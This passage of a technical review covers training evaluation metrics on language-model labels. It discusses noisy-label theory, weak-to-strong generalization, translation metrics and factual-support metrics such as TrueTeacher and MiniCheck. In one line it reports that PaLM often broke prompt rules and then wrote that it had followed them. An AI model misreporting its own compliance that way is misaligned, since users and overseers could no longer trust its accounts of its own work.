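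The fall to 0.5% probably overstates the improvement, because the same automatic check selected the training data and measured the result. The check covers only five types of claim. Badanin also trained the student on the first teacher's descriptions plus those from the second teacher that passed the check. The student was no more accurate, because the check had missed other invented events.

Chess is also unusually easy to check. A developer of a summary metric could discard a "faithful" label whenever the summary mentions a month that the article doesn't. This check would catch "October" in summary C, but not "unanimously" in summary B.

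### When wrong yes/no labels preserve the ranking

For yes/no labels, the effect of random errors has an exact formula. Suppose the teacher labels summaries "faithful" or "faulty". Let a be its false-positive rate, the share of faulty summaries it calls faithful. Let b be its false-negative rate, the share of faithful summaries it calls faulty. Let p be the probability that a summary of a given kind is faithful.

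The teacher can say "faithful" in two ways. Either the summary is faithful and the teacher is right, with probability p(1 − b), or the summary is faulty and the teacher is wrong, with probability (1 − p)a. Adding them gives:

P(teacher says "faithful") = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same for all texts, this is a straight line in p. When a + b is below 1, the line slopes upward, so a summary that is more likely to be faithful is also more likely to be labeled "faithful". A student that learns these probabilities exactly will rank summaries correctly, even though many of its training labels were wrong. When a + b equals 1, the labels contain no information, and when it is above 1, the ranking is reversed.

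The cut-off between classes does move. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a summary with a 60% chance of being faithful gets the label "faithful" only 46% of the time (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6). A student that accepts only summaries scoring above 0.5 would reject it. The right cut-off is (1 + a − b) / 2, which is 0.4 here. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives this shift and shows that weighting the two classes differently in the loss corrects it. On one artificial dataset, the paper's methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

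A developer needs to know a and b to correct the cut-off directly. If some summaries are certainly faulty and others certainly faithful, the developer can estimate a from the student's lowest predictions and b from its highest, because the formula equals a when p is 0 and 1 − b when p is 1. Otherwise the developer needs human labels.

Wrong labels in the test set also lower the measured ROC-AUC. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that constant error rates move the measured value toward 0.5 without changing which metric scores highest. For example, with a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and equal numbers of faithful and faulty summaries, a metric with a true ROC-AUC of 0.90 scores 0.75 against the teacher's labels.

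All this depends on a and b being constant. Suppose instead that the teacher is suspicious of short summaries and lenient with long ones:

| Summaries | Truly faithful (p) | False-positive rate (a) | False-negative rate (b) | Teacher says "faithful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Long | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

For short summaries the formula gives 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, and for long ones 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.73. A student trained on these labels would rank the long summaries higher, even though the short ones are more often faithful. More data would only reinforce the wrong order. The problem doesn't show in the teacher's accuracy, which is about 83% on the short summaries and 81% on the long ones.

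Some error rates that vary with the text are less harmful. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the labels preserve the ranking if errors are most common on borderline texts and become rarer as the right answer becomes clearer, with a further condition on how the two error rates differ. They tested this kind of noise by training two models on images of handwritten 6s and 7s, with about 30% of the labels flipped, mostly on images that were hard to tell apart. The models still classified 94–96% of new images correctly.

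If a and b are equal for each text and below one half, a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the classes correctly, although the ranking within each class may be wrong. That might be enough for a filter, but not for a metric that has to choose the better of two good translations.

### Assumptions that language models' labels break

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) plainly states the usual assumption in research on noisy labels, that among texts with the same true label, the chance of an error doesn't depend on the text's content. LLM labels often violate this assumption. A judge that favours long texts or its own style makes more mistakes on some texts than on others, including texts that aren't borderline.

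Much of this research also assumes that errors on different texts are independent. A teacher that misses "unanimously" in one summary will probably miss it in the next hundred, so a hundred such labels contain little more information than one. Averaging over ten thousand labels from one model and one prompt may therefore remove less error than the formulas predict.

Any reasonably accurate teacher meets the condition that a + b is below 1 over all summaries, but the condition can fail for one type of error. If a teacher accepts 95% of summaries with a wrong month and rejects 10% of correct summaries that mention a month, a + b is 1.05 for these summaries, and the wrong ones are slightly more likely than the correct ones to be labeled "faithful".

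Xia and colleagues' theory has a similar gap. They prove that a student trained on the teacher's two most likely labels tolerates more label noise than one trained on only the most likely label. The proof treats the teacher as a classifier trained on labels in which each class is mistaken for each other class at a fixed rate. They acknowledge that modern LLMs don't have the kind of architecture the proof assumes, so their experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

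### Agreement with the teacher and agreement with people

A common way to report on a student is to give its correlation with the teacher on new texts. By itself, this says little about its correlation with people. Let r1 be the Pearson correlation between student and teacher, and r2 the correlation between teacher and people, both on the same texts. The correlation between student and people must then lie in this range:

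r1 × r2 ± √[(1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)]

If the student's correlation with the teacher is 0.9 and the teacher's correlation with people is 0.6, the student's correlation with people can be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.89. The middle of that range is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the range extends √(0.19 × 0.64), or about 0.35, on either side.

The formula comes from geometry. If we subtract the mean from each set of scores, we can treat each set as an arrow, and the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26°, and 0.6 is about 53°. The angle between the student's arrow and the human one can then be anywhere between the difference of these angles, 27°, and their sum, 79°, so the student's correlation with the human scores is between 0.19 and 0.89.

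The middle value, 0.54, is the student's correlation with people if its departures from the teacher are unrelated to human judgment. The correlation is higher if the student corrects the teacher's mistakes and lower if it makes new ones. The range is narrower when the teacher is better. If both correlations are 0.9, the student's correlation with people is at least 0.62. A perfect copy of the 0.6 teacher would also have a correlation of 0.6 with people, so a student has to differ from its teacher to do better.

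### How a student can beat its teacher

The simplest way for a student to outperform its teacher is to average out the noise in the teacher's labels. Even with only one label per text, Xia and colleagues' student was more accurate on new texts than its teacher, GPT-3.5, on all six tasks. The gain was largest on question topics (from 77.2% to 81.0%) and smallest on medical abstracts (from 63.4% to 63.5%). TrueTeacher's student also beat its teacher at factual checking.

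A student may also gain from specialising. A general model has to infer from a prompt what counts as an error, whereas training adjusts the whole student to one task. In Badanin's comparison of students, a 1-billion-parameter model matched its 31-billion-parameter teacher at describing games accurately after 65 minutes of training on one processor. The feature card supported 88.2% of the student's checkable claims and 88.3% of the teacher's. However, this student did not surpass its teacher, and in most experiments it is hard to separate the effects of specialisation from those of averaging.

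In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Moniri and Hassani prove versions of both effects for simple models. A student can compensate for a teacher that overfitted its training data, and a student whose built-in biases suit the task better can outperform its teacher. They add a third mechanism: the student may have learned things in pretraining that the teacher never did.

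Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this third idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a weak model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a stronger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the stronger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling.

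The students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. Across 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap between the weakest teacher and the ceiling. An extra loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to training a metric. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 80%, such a student would reach 62%.

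Most students of this kind were larger than their teachers, but models trained as evaluation metrics are usually smaller than theirs. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) notes the same contrast with ordinary distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The difference matters because Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller ones did. A small student of a frontier model probably has little relevant knowledge that its teacher lacks. Its best chance of improving on its teacher is to average out noise, which doesn't correct systematic error.

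Training for longer can also undo the gain. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall before the student had gone through the data once, as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on chatbot preferences and 15 on the language tasks, but they could find that moment only by using correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a similar sequence in a simplified model with plentiful data, where the student corrects labels early on but can get worse if overtrained.

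Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy the teacher exactly. The student can therefore beat the teacher only if something stops it from fitting the errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues that the student corrects the teacher's mistakes when it cannot reproduce them without making additional ones. If the teacher wrongly accepts one summary out of fifty similar ones, a student that treats all fifty alike can only copy the mistake by getting the other forty-nine wrong. But if the teacher wrongly accepts every long summary, the student can copy the mistake by learning to accept long summaries.

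Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this into an exact statement for squared error and a simple class of students, those that capture as much of the labels as a fixed set of features allows:

student's error = the part of the truth it cannot represent + the part of the teacher's error it can represent

In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations that differ only in whether the student can represent the largest part of that error. The student's error is 6 when it can and 3 when it cannot. The more accurate of two teachers may therefore be the worse choice if its errors are easier to learn.

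A developer cannot use more unlabelled text to determine whether a student is more accurate than its teacher. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical texts, teacher labels and students. In one, the student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's, and in the other it is 1 higher. These figures depend on their simplified student, but the problem applies to any student. If the human scores of long summaries were half a point lower and the teacher's error on them half a point higher, the teacher's labels would be the same.

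## Translation metrics

Translation has many human ratings that researchers can use to check a metric trained on a language model's labels. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that WMT's public ratings from 2015 to 2023 cover nearly 50 language pairs. Researchers can train a metric without any human ratings, then compare it with people's scores or with a metric trained on human ratings.

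### Adding languages to a metric trained on human ratings

Mohtashami and colleagues extended a BLEURT-like metric to languages with few or no ratings, using only a collection of text in each language. They took the first sentence of each line from a large web crawl and dropped fragments such as dates and comment counts. PaLM then wrote a second version of each sentence. Some prompts told it to keep the meaning without reusing any of the original words, and others told it to change a few words so that the meaning changed a lot. PaLM had to explain its changes before writing the new sentence, because without this step it often broke the rules and then wrote that it had followed them.

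PaLM still deviated from the prompts too often for the prompts to serve as labels. Mohtashami and colleagues therefore had it score every pair from 0 to 4 in a separate step and used the probability-weighted average of the scores as the label. Finally, they removed pairs whose two texts were nearly identical or very different in length.

The student was mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. The baseline version was trained only on the human ratings used to train BLEURT. Other versions were also trained on PaLM's pairs for three, seven or nine languages. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores, averaged over five training runs. An asterisk marks languages for which the training data included PaLM's pairs.

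| Language | Human ratings only | With 3 languages | With 7 languages | With 9 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.273 | 0.289* | 0.300* | 0.300* |
| Urdu | 0.261 | 0.260 | 0.264* | 0.279* |
| Mongolian | 0.142 | 0.152* | 0.149* | 0.156* |
| Punjabi | 0.184 | 0.171 | 0.185* | 0.194* |
| Persian | 0.418 | 0.424 | 0.421 | 0.425* |
| Arabic | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.225 | 0.236* |
| Macedonian | 0.265 | 0.278 | 0.268* | 0.266* |
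| Spanish | 0.321 | 0.316* | 0.312* | 0.315* |
| Belarusian | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.201* | 0.199* |

The full mixture helped in seven of the nine languages, but the average correlation rose only from 0.256 to 0.263. Most of the student's ability came from pretraining and from human ratings in other languages, which already gave it a correlation of 0.273 on Amharic.

It is also unclear whether training on labels in a language improves the metric for that language. Adding Urdu pairs to the training mixture barely changed performance on Urdu, and adding Arabic and Persian pairs improved it more. Performance on Macedonian was best before the mixture contained any Macedonian, and performance on Belarusian fell once Belarusian pairs were included. Mohtashami and colleagues suspect that the cause is errors in PaLM's scores or a mismatch between the sentences PaLM rewrote and the output of real translation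 systems.

When PaLM scored translations directly, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.163 on Arabic and 0.105 on Mongolian, below the baseline student's 0.210 and 0.123. Training on PaLM's labels still improved the student slightly in both languages. The student may have averaged out some of the noise in the labels, or it may have benefited from training on more text in those languages.

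Small differences in the table are weak evidence. A single rater scored each test example, and the published standard errors cover only the variation between training runs, not the choice of test sentences. With 1,500 test examples, a correlation of 0.27 has a sampling error of about 0.024, nearly as large as the Amharic gain. Part of that error cancels when students are compared, because they all scored the same examples, but a gain of 0.01 could still easily be due to chance.

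*The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) tested PaLM 2 as a judge of translations between English and either Kazakh or Gujarati. A version of MetricX, a metric trained on human ratings but none for these language pairs, correlated better with human judgments than PaLM 2 did in all four directions. For English to Gujarati, its correlation was 0.701, against 0.621 for the best PaLM 2 judge. Language model judges have improved a lot since then, so the result might be different now.

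*SSA-COMET* (2025) cites several studies in which learned metrics and prompted models both did poorly on under-represented African languages. An earlier metric, AfriCOMET, combined a model specialised in African languages with human ratings from elsewhere, but its scores were still inconsistent with human judgments in Twi. *SSA-COMET* therefore collected new human ratings.

### A student that writes error reports

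In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a metric without any human ratings. GPT-4 first wrote 10,000 sentences covering 100 subject areas. For each sentence, Xu and colleagues specified the number, type and severity of the errors they wanted. GPT-4 returned a paraphrase of the sentence to serve as the reference, a version containing the errors, and a location and explanation for each error. The paraphrase was meant to stop the metric from relying on surface differences between the two texts.

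Unlike Mohtashami and colleagues, they used the requested errors as the labels, which can therefore be wrong. Their sample prompt asks for one major grammar error, but GPT-4 replaced "overwhelming the reader" with "making the reader bored", which is grammatical but changes the meaning. The score would still be right, because it depends only on the number of major and minor errors, but the student would learn the wrong type of error.

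The student was LLaMA-7B, an open model that is small for a generative model. It reads a reference and a translation and writes a report of up to five errors, and a fixed rule converts the errors to a score. Its first reports contained mistakes. In one, it marked "whole family loves reading" as an addition by the translator, although the phrase appeared only in the reference.

Xu and colleagues listed ten such failures and used GPT-4 to look for them. The student wrote several reports on each of a set of real translations, and GPT-4 answered questions about every report, such as whether the marked words occurred in the translation. Each error in a report has four fields (type, location, severity and explanation), and the report's grade is the share of fields that are correct. If a report lists four errors, and one is a false alarm (which makes all four of its fields wrong) and another has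 the wrong severity, the grade is 11 out of 16. The researchers then trained the student on the best report for each translation.

This made the reports more accurate but hardly changed how well the scores agreed with human scores. Three people checked reports on 100 translations, and the average share of correct fields rose from 0.773 to 0.879. The Kendall correlation with human scores went from 0.404 to 0.403, and the Pearson correlation from 0.515 to 0.519. The score only counts errors, so correcting an error's location or explanation can't change it. Removing false alarms can, and those fell by more than half, but this apparently hardly changed the order of the translations. A developer who only read the reports would have overestimated how much the metric had improved.

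On Chinese–English translations from the 2022 WMT contest, the finished metric came close to the best ones trained on human ratings:

| Metric | Training labels | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Human | 0.428 | 0.585 |
| MetricX-XXL | Human | 0.427 | 0.581 |
| InstructScore | GPT-4 | 0.403 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4 judge | None (prompted) | 0.382 | 0.374 |
| BLEURT-20 | Human | 0.361 | 0.430 |

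Xu and colleagues call this "on par" with COMET-22, which seems generous given the gap in Pearson correlation. The student did beat a prompted GPT-4. Xu and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's low Pearson correlation to its giving many translations the same score, so part of the student's advantage probably comes from counting errors instead of asking for a single number.

InstructScore was weaker on news, a type of text that WMT's human ratings cover well. On English–German it did worse than COMET-22, BLEURT-20 and judges based on GPT-3.5, probably in part because LLaMA's training data contained little German. It compared better outside translation. BLEURT-20 was still slightly better on descriptions of data tables, for which it had been trained on human ratings. But on sentences written from a few given concepts, InstructScore agreed with people's rankings of pairs 58.2% of the time, against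 39.5% for BLEURT-20. InstructScore also did better on dialogue written from keywords, a task missing from its training data, though that test had only 202 examples.

### Labels from GPT-4o compared with human labels

InstructScore and COMET-22 differ in their underlying models as well as their labels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) isolates this effect better. It trains pairs of COMET models that score a translation without a reference, one in each pair on error annotations from GPT-4o and the other on human annotations. GPT-4o annotated 20,703 Chinese–English segments and 10,121 English–German segments.

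The next table shows Pearson correlations with human scores on new segments, first overall and then within quality bands. The bands are based on the human score, where 1 means the annotator found no errors.

| Language pair | Human score | Segments | Student with human labels | Student with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | All | 4,806 | 0.470 | 0.513 |
| | 0.9–1.0 | 2,592 | 0.019 | −0.157 |
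| | 0.8–0.9 | 910 | 0.063 | −0.005 |
| | Below 0.8 | 1,304 | 0.434 | 0.523 |
| English–German | All | 1,187 | 0.503 | 0.447 |
| | 0.9–1.0 | 796 | −0.041 | −0.135 |
| | 0.8–0.9 | 145 | 0.055 | −0.034 |
| | Below 0.8 | 216 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's labels led to a higher Pearson correlation only for Chinese–English, although they write that this happened for both language pairs. On English–German, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels had a lower Pearson correlation (0.447 against 0.503) and a much lower Spearman correlation (0.188 against 0.325).

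On poor translations, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels did at least as well as the one trained on human labels. Its advantage was clear in Chinese–English but too small to mean much in English–German. Among near-perfect translations, the student trained on human labels could not distinguish better from worse, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels tended to give higher scores to translations that people had scored lower. This tendency was weak, but it appeared in both language pairs and is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, so another run could give somewhat different figures.

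The bands help explain the overall results. The few translations with very low scores, where GPT-4o's labels worked well, weigh heavily in Pearson correlation, while the many near-perfect ones count for more in Spearman. On Chinese–English, the student trained on GPT-4o labels had a higher Pearson correlation but a lower Spearman correlation (0.381 against 0.410). Near-perfect translations made up 54% of the Chinese–English test segments and 67% of the English–German ones, which may partly explain why the English–German student had lower correlations on both measures.

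The GPT-4o labels look like a good substitute when a team wants to filter out bad translations. They look much worse when a team is choosing between two strong translation systems, because most of the output from both would fall in the top band.

### How an over-strict teacher could cause this

In early tests on Chinese–English, GPT-4o marked 3.29 errors per segment, while human annotators marked 1.59. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 also marked more errors than people did. Fernandes and colleagues found a related pattern in PaLM 2, whose marked errors averaged about five words, compared with two for human annotators.

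The models did not invent most of the extra errors. GPT-4o labeled "The battery is working" a major error because the Chinese sentence means that the battery is in use. Wang and colleagues agree with this label, and think the models often marked subtle errors that people had left unmarked. A test against human scores still counts such labels as wrong.

A teacher model that is too strict does little harm to the ranking of poor translations. Suppose people give three poor translations penalties of 10, 15 and 20. If the teacher adds up to 4 points to each, their order stays the same. But if people give three good translations penalties of 0, 1 and 2, additions of up to 4 points could turn these into 4, 3 and 2, which reverses the order. A student trained on such labels can therefore rank poor translations well but fail on good ones.

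But random additions would only lower the correlation among good translations to about zero. For the correlation to be negative, the teacher must penalise some of the translations that people consider cleanest or excuse some of the flaws that people mark. Wang and colleagues' method of controlling GPT-4o's strictness may have led it to excuse some of those flaws.

They had GPT-4o rate the severity of each error from 1 to 5, counted 4 and 5 as major and 3 as minor, and discarded the rest. This reduced the average from 2.67 errors per segment to 1.39, slightly below the human figure, and slightly improved GPT-4o's correlation with human annotators. However, the Chinese–English prompt included an example in which a comma splice (two sentences joined only by a comma) had a severity of 2. Wang and colleagues list comma splices among the most common errors, and the cut-off would have removed them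 if GPT-4o followed the example.

The student would then have learned to rate a translation with a comma splice as perfect and a fluent but slightly free one as faulty, while many human annotators would have done the opposite. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the cause may be different for English–German, where the prompt used different examples. Still, the explanation suggests that matching the average number of errors that humans mark is not enough, because the teacher can mark the same number but choose different ones.

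### Newer teachers and larger students

Jawade and Wolfe (2026), in *TQLite*, used stronger teachers and tried to remove unreliable labels. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 marked errors in translations drawn from a pool of 3 million. Jawade and Wolfe kept the 99,214 translations on which the two models' scores matched exactly, and a third model merged the two error lists. They trained students from Google's Gemma 3 family on the merged labels and tested them on the 2022 WMT data.

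| Metric | Labels | Item-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (uses a reference) | Human | 57.4% |
| o1 (teacher) | None (prompted) | 56.4% |
| o3 (teacher) | None (prompted) | 56.1% |
| CometKiwi (no reference) | Human | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained | o1 and o3 | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | None (prompted) | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained | o1 and o3 | 53.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | None (prompted) | 53.4% |

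Under this measure the metric must also predict ties correctly, so random guessing would score about 33%. The larger student recovered more than half of the gap to its teachers and nearly matched CometKiwi. The smaller student learned nothing useful, and its accuracy at ranking whole translation systems fell from 86.5% to 82.5%. The larger student's score also depended on the amount of training data. With 10,000 examples it was 51.6%, lower than with no training.

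Filtering the training data by teacher agreement improved accuracy. With 20,000 training examples, accuracy was 53.5% when the teachers agreed exactly on every example and 51.2% when the data included examples with wide disagreement. But Jawade and Wolfe warn that the student may still inherit its teachers' biases, and that the filter may remove the more difficult errors.

For languages that already have human ratings, training on LLM labels has not produced a better metric than the best human-trained ones. A small number of artificial examples can still improve a metric trained on human ratings, and these examples don't need an LLM to label them. Juraska and colleagues added translations that they had damaged by rule, each with a fixed penalty, such as the maximum for a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. With these examples, their metric scored a translation with missing content below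 the intact version 96.3% of the time, compared with 68.8% without them. For missing punctuation, accuracy rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%.

### How much human annotators disagree

All these comparisons treat human scores as correct. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) examined how justified this is in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They compared four language models with professional annotators on two WMT datasets and on a private collection covering 70 language pairs, in which two people had independently annotated every text. Krippendorff's alpha between human annotators was below 0.667 for nearly all language pairs. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, though Almaghout and colleagues doubt that it is realistic for such a subjective task.

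Human annotators disagreed most about minor errors, which distinguish one good translation from another. On data from the 2023 WMT contest, the F1 between human annotators was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The language models were close to the human level on major errors (0.31 to 0.43) but far below it on minor ones (0.12 to 0.17). When human annotators judged which texts had no errors, their F1 with each other was only 0.10. The texts were several paragraphs long, so almost any annotator could find something to mark. On WMT's 2025 data, where annotators used a simpler scheme, the F1 for error-free texts was 0.47.

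Even an ideal metric would have a low correlation in the top band of the GPT-4o study, where the correlations were near zero, because whether a translation scored 0.95 or 1.0 often depends on who annotated it. If two annotators' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, the best possible correlation between a metric and either annotator's scores is √r. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of annotators in part of their data and found correlations of 0.287 for one large group of shared segments and 0.036 for another, which would limit a metric to 0.54 and 0.19. Their student with human labels reached 0.470 on Chinese–English, so the limit of 0.19 can't be typical of the data, but the limit of 0.54 is only a little above the students' actual results.

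This kind of disagreement would hide real differences between metrics, but it would not explain why one student's scores correlated negatively with people's. With only one rater per test example, as in the PaLM study, it is impossible to tell how much of a low correlation is due to the metric.

Human disagreement can also make a teacher look better than it is. In the 70-language collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human annotators significantly more than the annotators agreed with each other in 25 language pairs, and significantly less in 7. But 20 of those 25 pairs did not include English, and human agreement was lowest in such pairs. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, the two rounds of human annotation agreed no better than chance, and Gemini agreed much more with one round than the other. Almaghout and colleagues take this as a sign that one round was faulty, and caution against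 concluding from such results that a model can replace people.

The models sometimes failed even where annotators agreed strongly with each other. In the 2025 data, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. Annotators and models both had instructions to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety. The annotators did so, with agreement above 0.90. All four models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, and their agreement with the annotators was worse than chance. A student trained on the models' labels would learn to reward translations that the annotators had given zero.

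## Metrics for factual support

A metric for factual support takes a source document and a claim, which may be one sentence or a whole summary, and scores whether the document supports the claim. A claim can be true and still unsupported, as when a summary gives the correct cost of the Mill Street bridge repairs but the article about the bridge doesn't mention a cost. Developers use these metrics to check summaries and chatbot answers that draw on retrieved documents.

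The task resembles natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one text follows from another. People have labelled large NLI datasets, such as ANLI, which has about 163,000 training examples, so developers can start from human labels even if nobody has rated any summaries. But NLI examples are usually much shorter than an article and its summary, and metrics trained only on them have had limited success with summaries. LLMs can label longer examples.

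### Labelling real summaries

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) wanted their student model to learn from errors that summarisers actually make. They fine-tuned five sizes of the T5 language model, the largest with 11 billion parameters, to write summaries, and ran all five on CNN and Daily Mail news articles. They then gave each article and summary to the teacher, FLAN-PaLM 540B, which output yes or no for whether the summary followed from the article. The teacher labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries as unsupported, and 14% of the largest model's. In total, it labelled about 1.4 million summaries, about a third of them as unsupported.

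The student was another copy of the 11-billion-parameter T5. It trained on equal numbers of supported and unsupported summaries, mixed with ANLI. The table gives ROC-AUC, multiplied by 100, on five sets of summaries that people had labelled.

| Test set | T5-11B with ANLI only | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 77.9 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| QAGS-X | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| FRANK | 82.1 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
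| SummEval | 80.5 | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| QAGS-C | 89.4 | 85.2 | 89.4 |
| Average | 82.7 | 84.9 | 87.8 |

The student had about a fiftieth of the teacher's parameters but outperformed it on all five sets, probably because the student averaged out some of the teacher's errors and specialised in one task.

However, both models had also learned from human labels. FLAN-PaLM's training included NLI data, and the student trained on ANLI. Gekhman and colleagues also used 1,431 human-labelled summaries to choose the teacher's prompt and to decide which version of the student to keep. In smaller experiments, a student trained on 100,000 of the teacher's labels and no ANLI averaged 85.2, compared with 82.0 for ANLI alone and 86.4 for both. The LLM labels were therefore more useful than the human NLI labels, although Gekhman and colleagues still used human-labelled summaries to choose which version of each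 student to keep.

### Real and damaged summaries

Earlier methods damaged good summaries instead of labelling real ones. Gekhman and colleagues compared four of them with their own method under the same conditions. DocNLI replaces words in summaries written by people. FactCC takes sentences from the article and applies rules, such as adding a negation or swapping names. FactEdit and Falsesum delete phrases from a summary and have a model fill the gaps. The researchers trained a separate T5-11B student on 100,000 examples from each method, all based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They tested the students on summaries of articles from the same source and from XSum, a different news collection.

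| Training data | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only (baseline) | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| FactEdit | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 |

On the new source, students trained on damaged summaries scored between 4 and 20 points below the baseline, while the TrueTeacher student scored slightly above it. Adding ANLI to the damaged summaries raised the scores, but all four students stayed below the baseline. Testing only on the familiar source would have favored Falsesum over TrueTeacher.

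The comparison probably overstates how well training on real summaries transfers. Although the TrueTeacher student had not seen XSum's articles, it had seen the style of their summaries, because the five summarisers were trained on XSum's summaries. Most of the damaged examples, by contrast, started from summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. TrueTeacher's advantage might therefore be smaller on a collection whose summary style was new to all the students.

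Damaged summaries also had more wrong labels. One article described a fire engine that nearly disappeared into a water-logged sinkhole. Falsesum changed "sinkhole" to "water" and labelled the result as unsupported, although the article arguably supports it. To separate the effect of wrong labels from that of unrealistic summaries, Gekhman and colleagues changed one at a time, with ANLI in every training set:

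| Summaries | Labels | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged (Falsesum) | Falsesum's own | 80.8 |
| Damaged (Falsesum) | FLAN-PaLM's | 85.3 |
| Real (TrueTeacher) | FLAN-PaLM's, with some flipped | 85.5 |
| Real (TrueTeacher) | FLAN-PaLM's | 86.4 |

In the third row, they flipped enough labels to match Falsesum's estimated accuracy of 83.5%. Either change alone brought most of the improvement, so they conclude that realistic summaries and correct labels matter about equally. But they flipped labels at random, whereas Falsesum's wrong labels tend to come from harmless edits. The third row probably understates the harm from Falsesum's labels, because a student can average out random errors more easily. The second row suggests that a developer who already has damaged texts could improve the training data by having an LLM relabel them.

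### More accurate labels without a better student

Ten researchers with experience in factual checking reviewed 100 of TrueTeacher's labels and found 89 correct. In ten of the 11 errors, the teacher model had labeled an unsupported summary "supported", so a fifth of the "supported" labels were wrong, compared with 2% of the "unsupported" ones.

Gekhman and colleagues therefore asked the teacher whether it was sure of each "supported" label, and dropped the example if it answered no. This removed 15% of the data and made the remaining labels about 5% more accurate, but the student's average ROC-AUC was 86.0 with the filter and 86.4 without it. They suggest that the labels were already good and that the student could tolerate some noise.

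The formula for wrong yes/no labels supports this explanation. In the sample of 100, the teacher accepted 17% of the unsupported summaries and rejected 2% of the supported ones. If these rates are similar across kinds of summary, they are too low to change the ranking that the student should learn. The filter might still help a developer who needs yes/no verdicts.

### Summaries in 45 languages

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the method with a multilingual summariser and a multilingual student. FLAN-PaLM labelled summaries in English, French, Spanish and German, and the student trained on 25,000 examples in each language as well as human-labelled NLI data. Compared with training on NLI data alone, this raised ROC-AUC in 35 of the 45 languages in a test set of human-labelled summaries, and the average over all examples rose from 71.6 to 75.3. Using the same number of examples, all in English,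 improved results in 32 languages and raised the average to 73.8.

Of the 35 gains, 33 were in languages with no LLM labels of their own. The other two were in French and Spanish. English also had labels but did not improve, and German had labels but was not in the test. PaLM's labels for translations showed the same pattern. This is encouraging for a team whose language has no ratings and no teacher model that handles it well.

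The results for individual languages are much less certain, because each had only 70 test summaries. ROC-AUC rose from 62.2 to 75.7 for Igbo and fell from 88.8 to 81.2 for Russian, but with so few examples, a single score can easily be 6 points too high or too low. The number of languages that improved is better evidence than the change in any one language.

### Writing documents to fit a claim

TrueTeacher needs realistic outputs to label, and developers don't always have them. For *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) wanted a metric that could also check chatbots' answers, including answers to questions that only experts could write. They used two methods to construct training examples with help from GPT models.

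The first method starts from a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that imply it only when combined. For "the bridge will close from May to August", the sentences could be "The bridge will close on 1 May" and "It will reopen four months later". GPT-4 then writes a document that supports the claim by including all the sentences. To create a document that does not support the claim, GPT-4 leaves out one sentence. A further check removes cases where the remaining information still implies the fact that sentence helped support.

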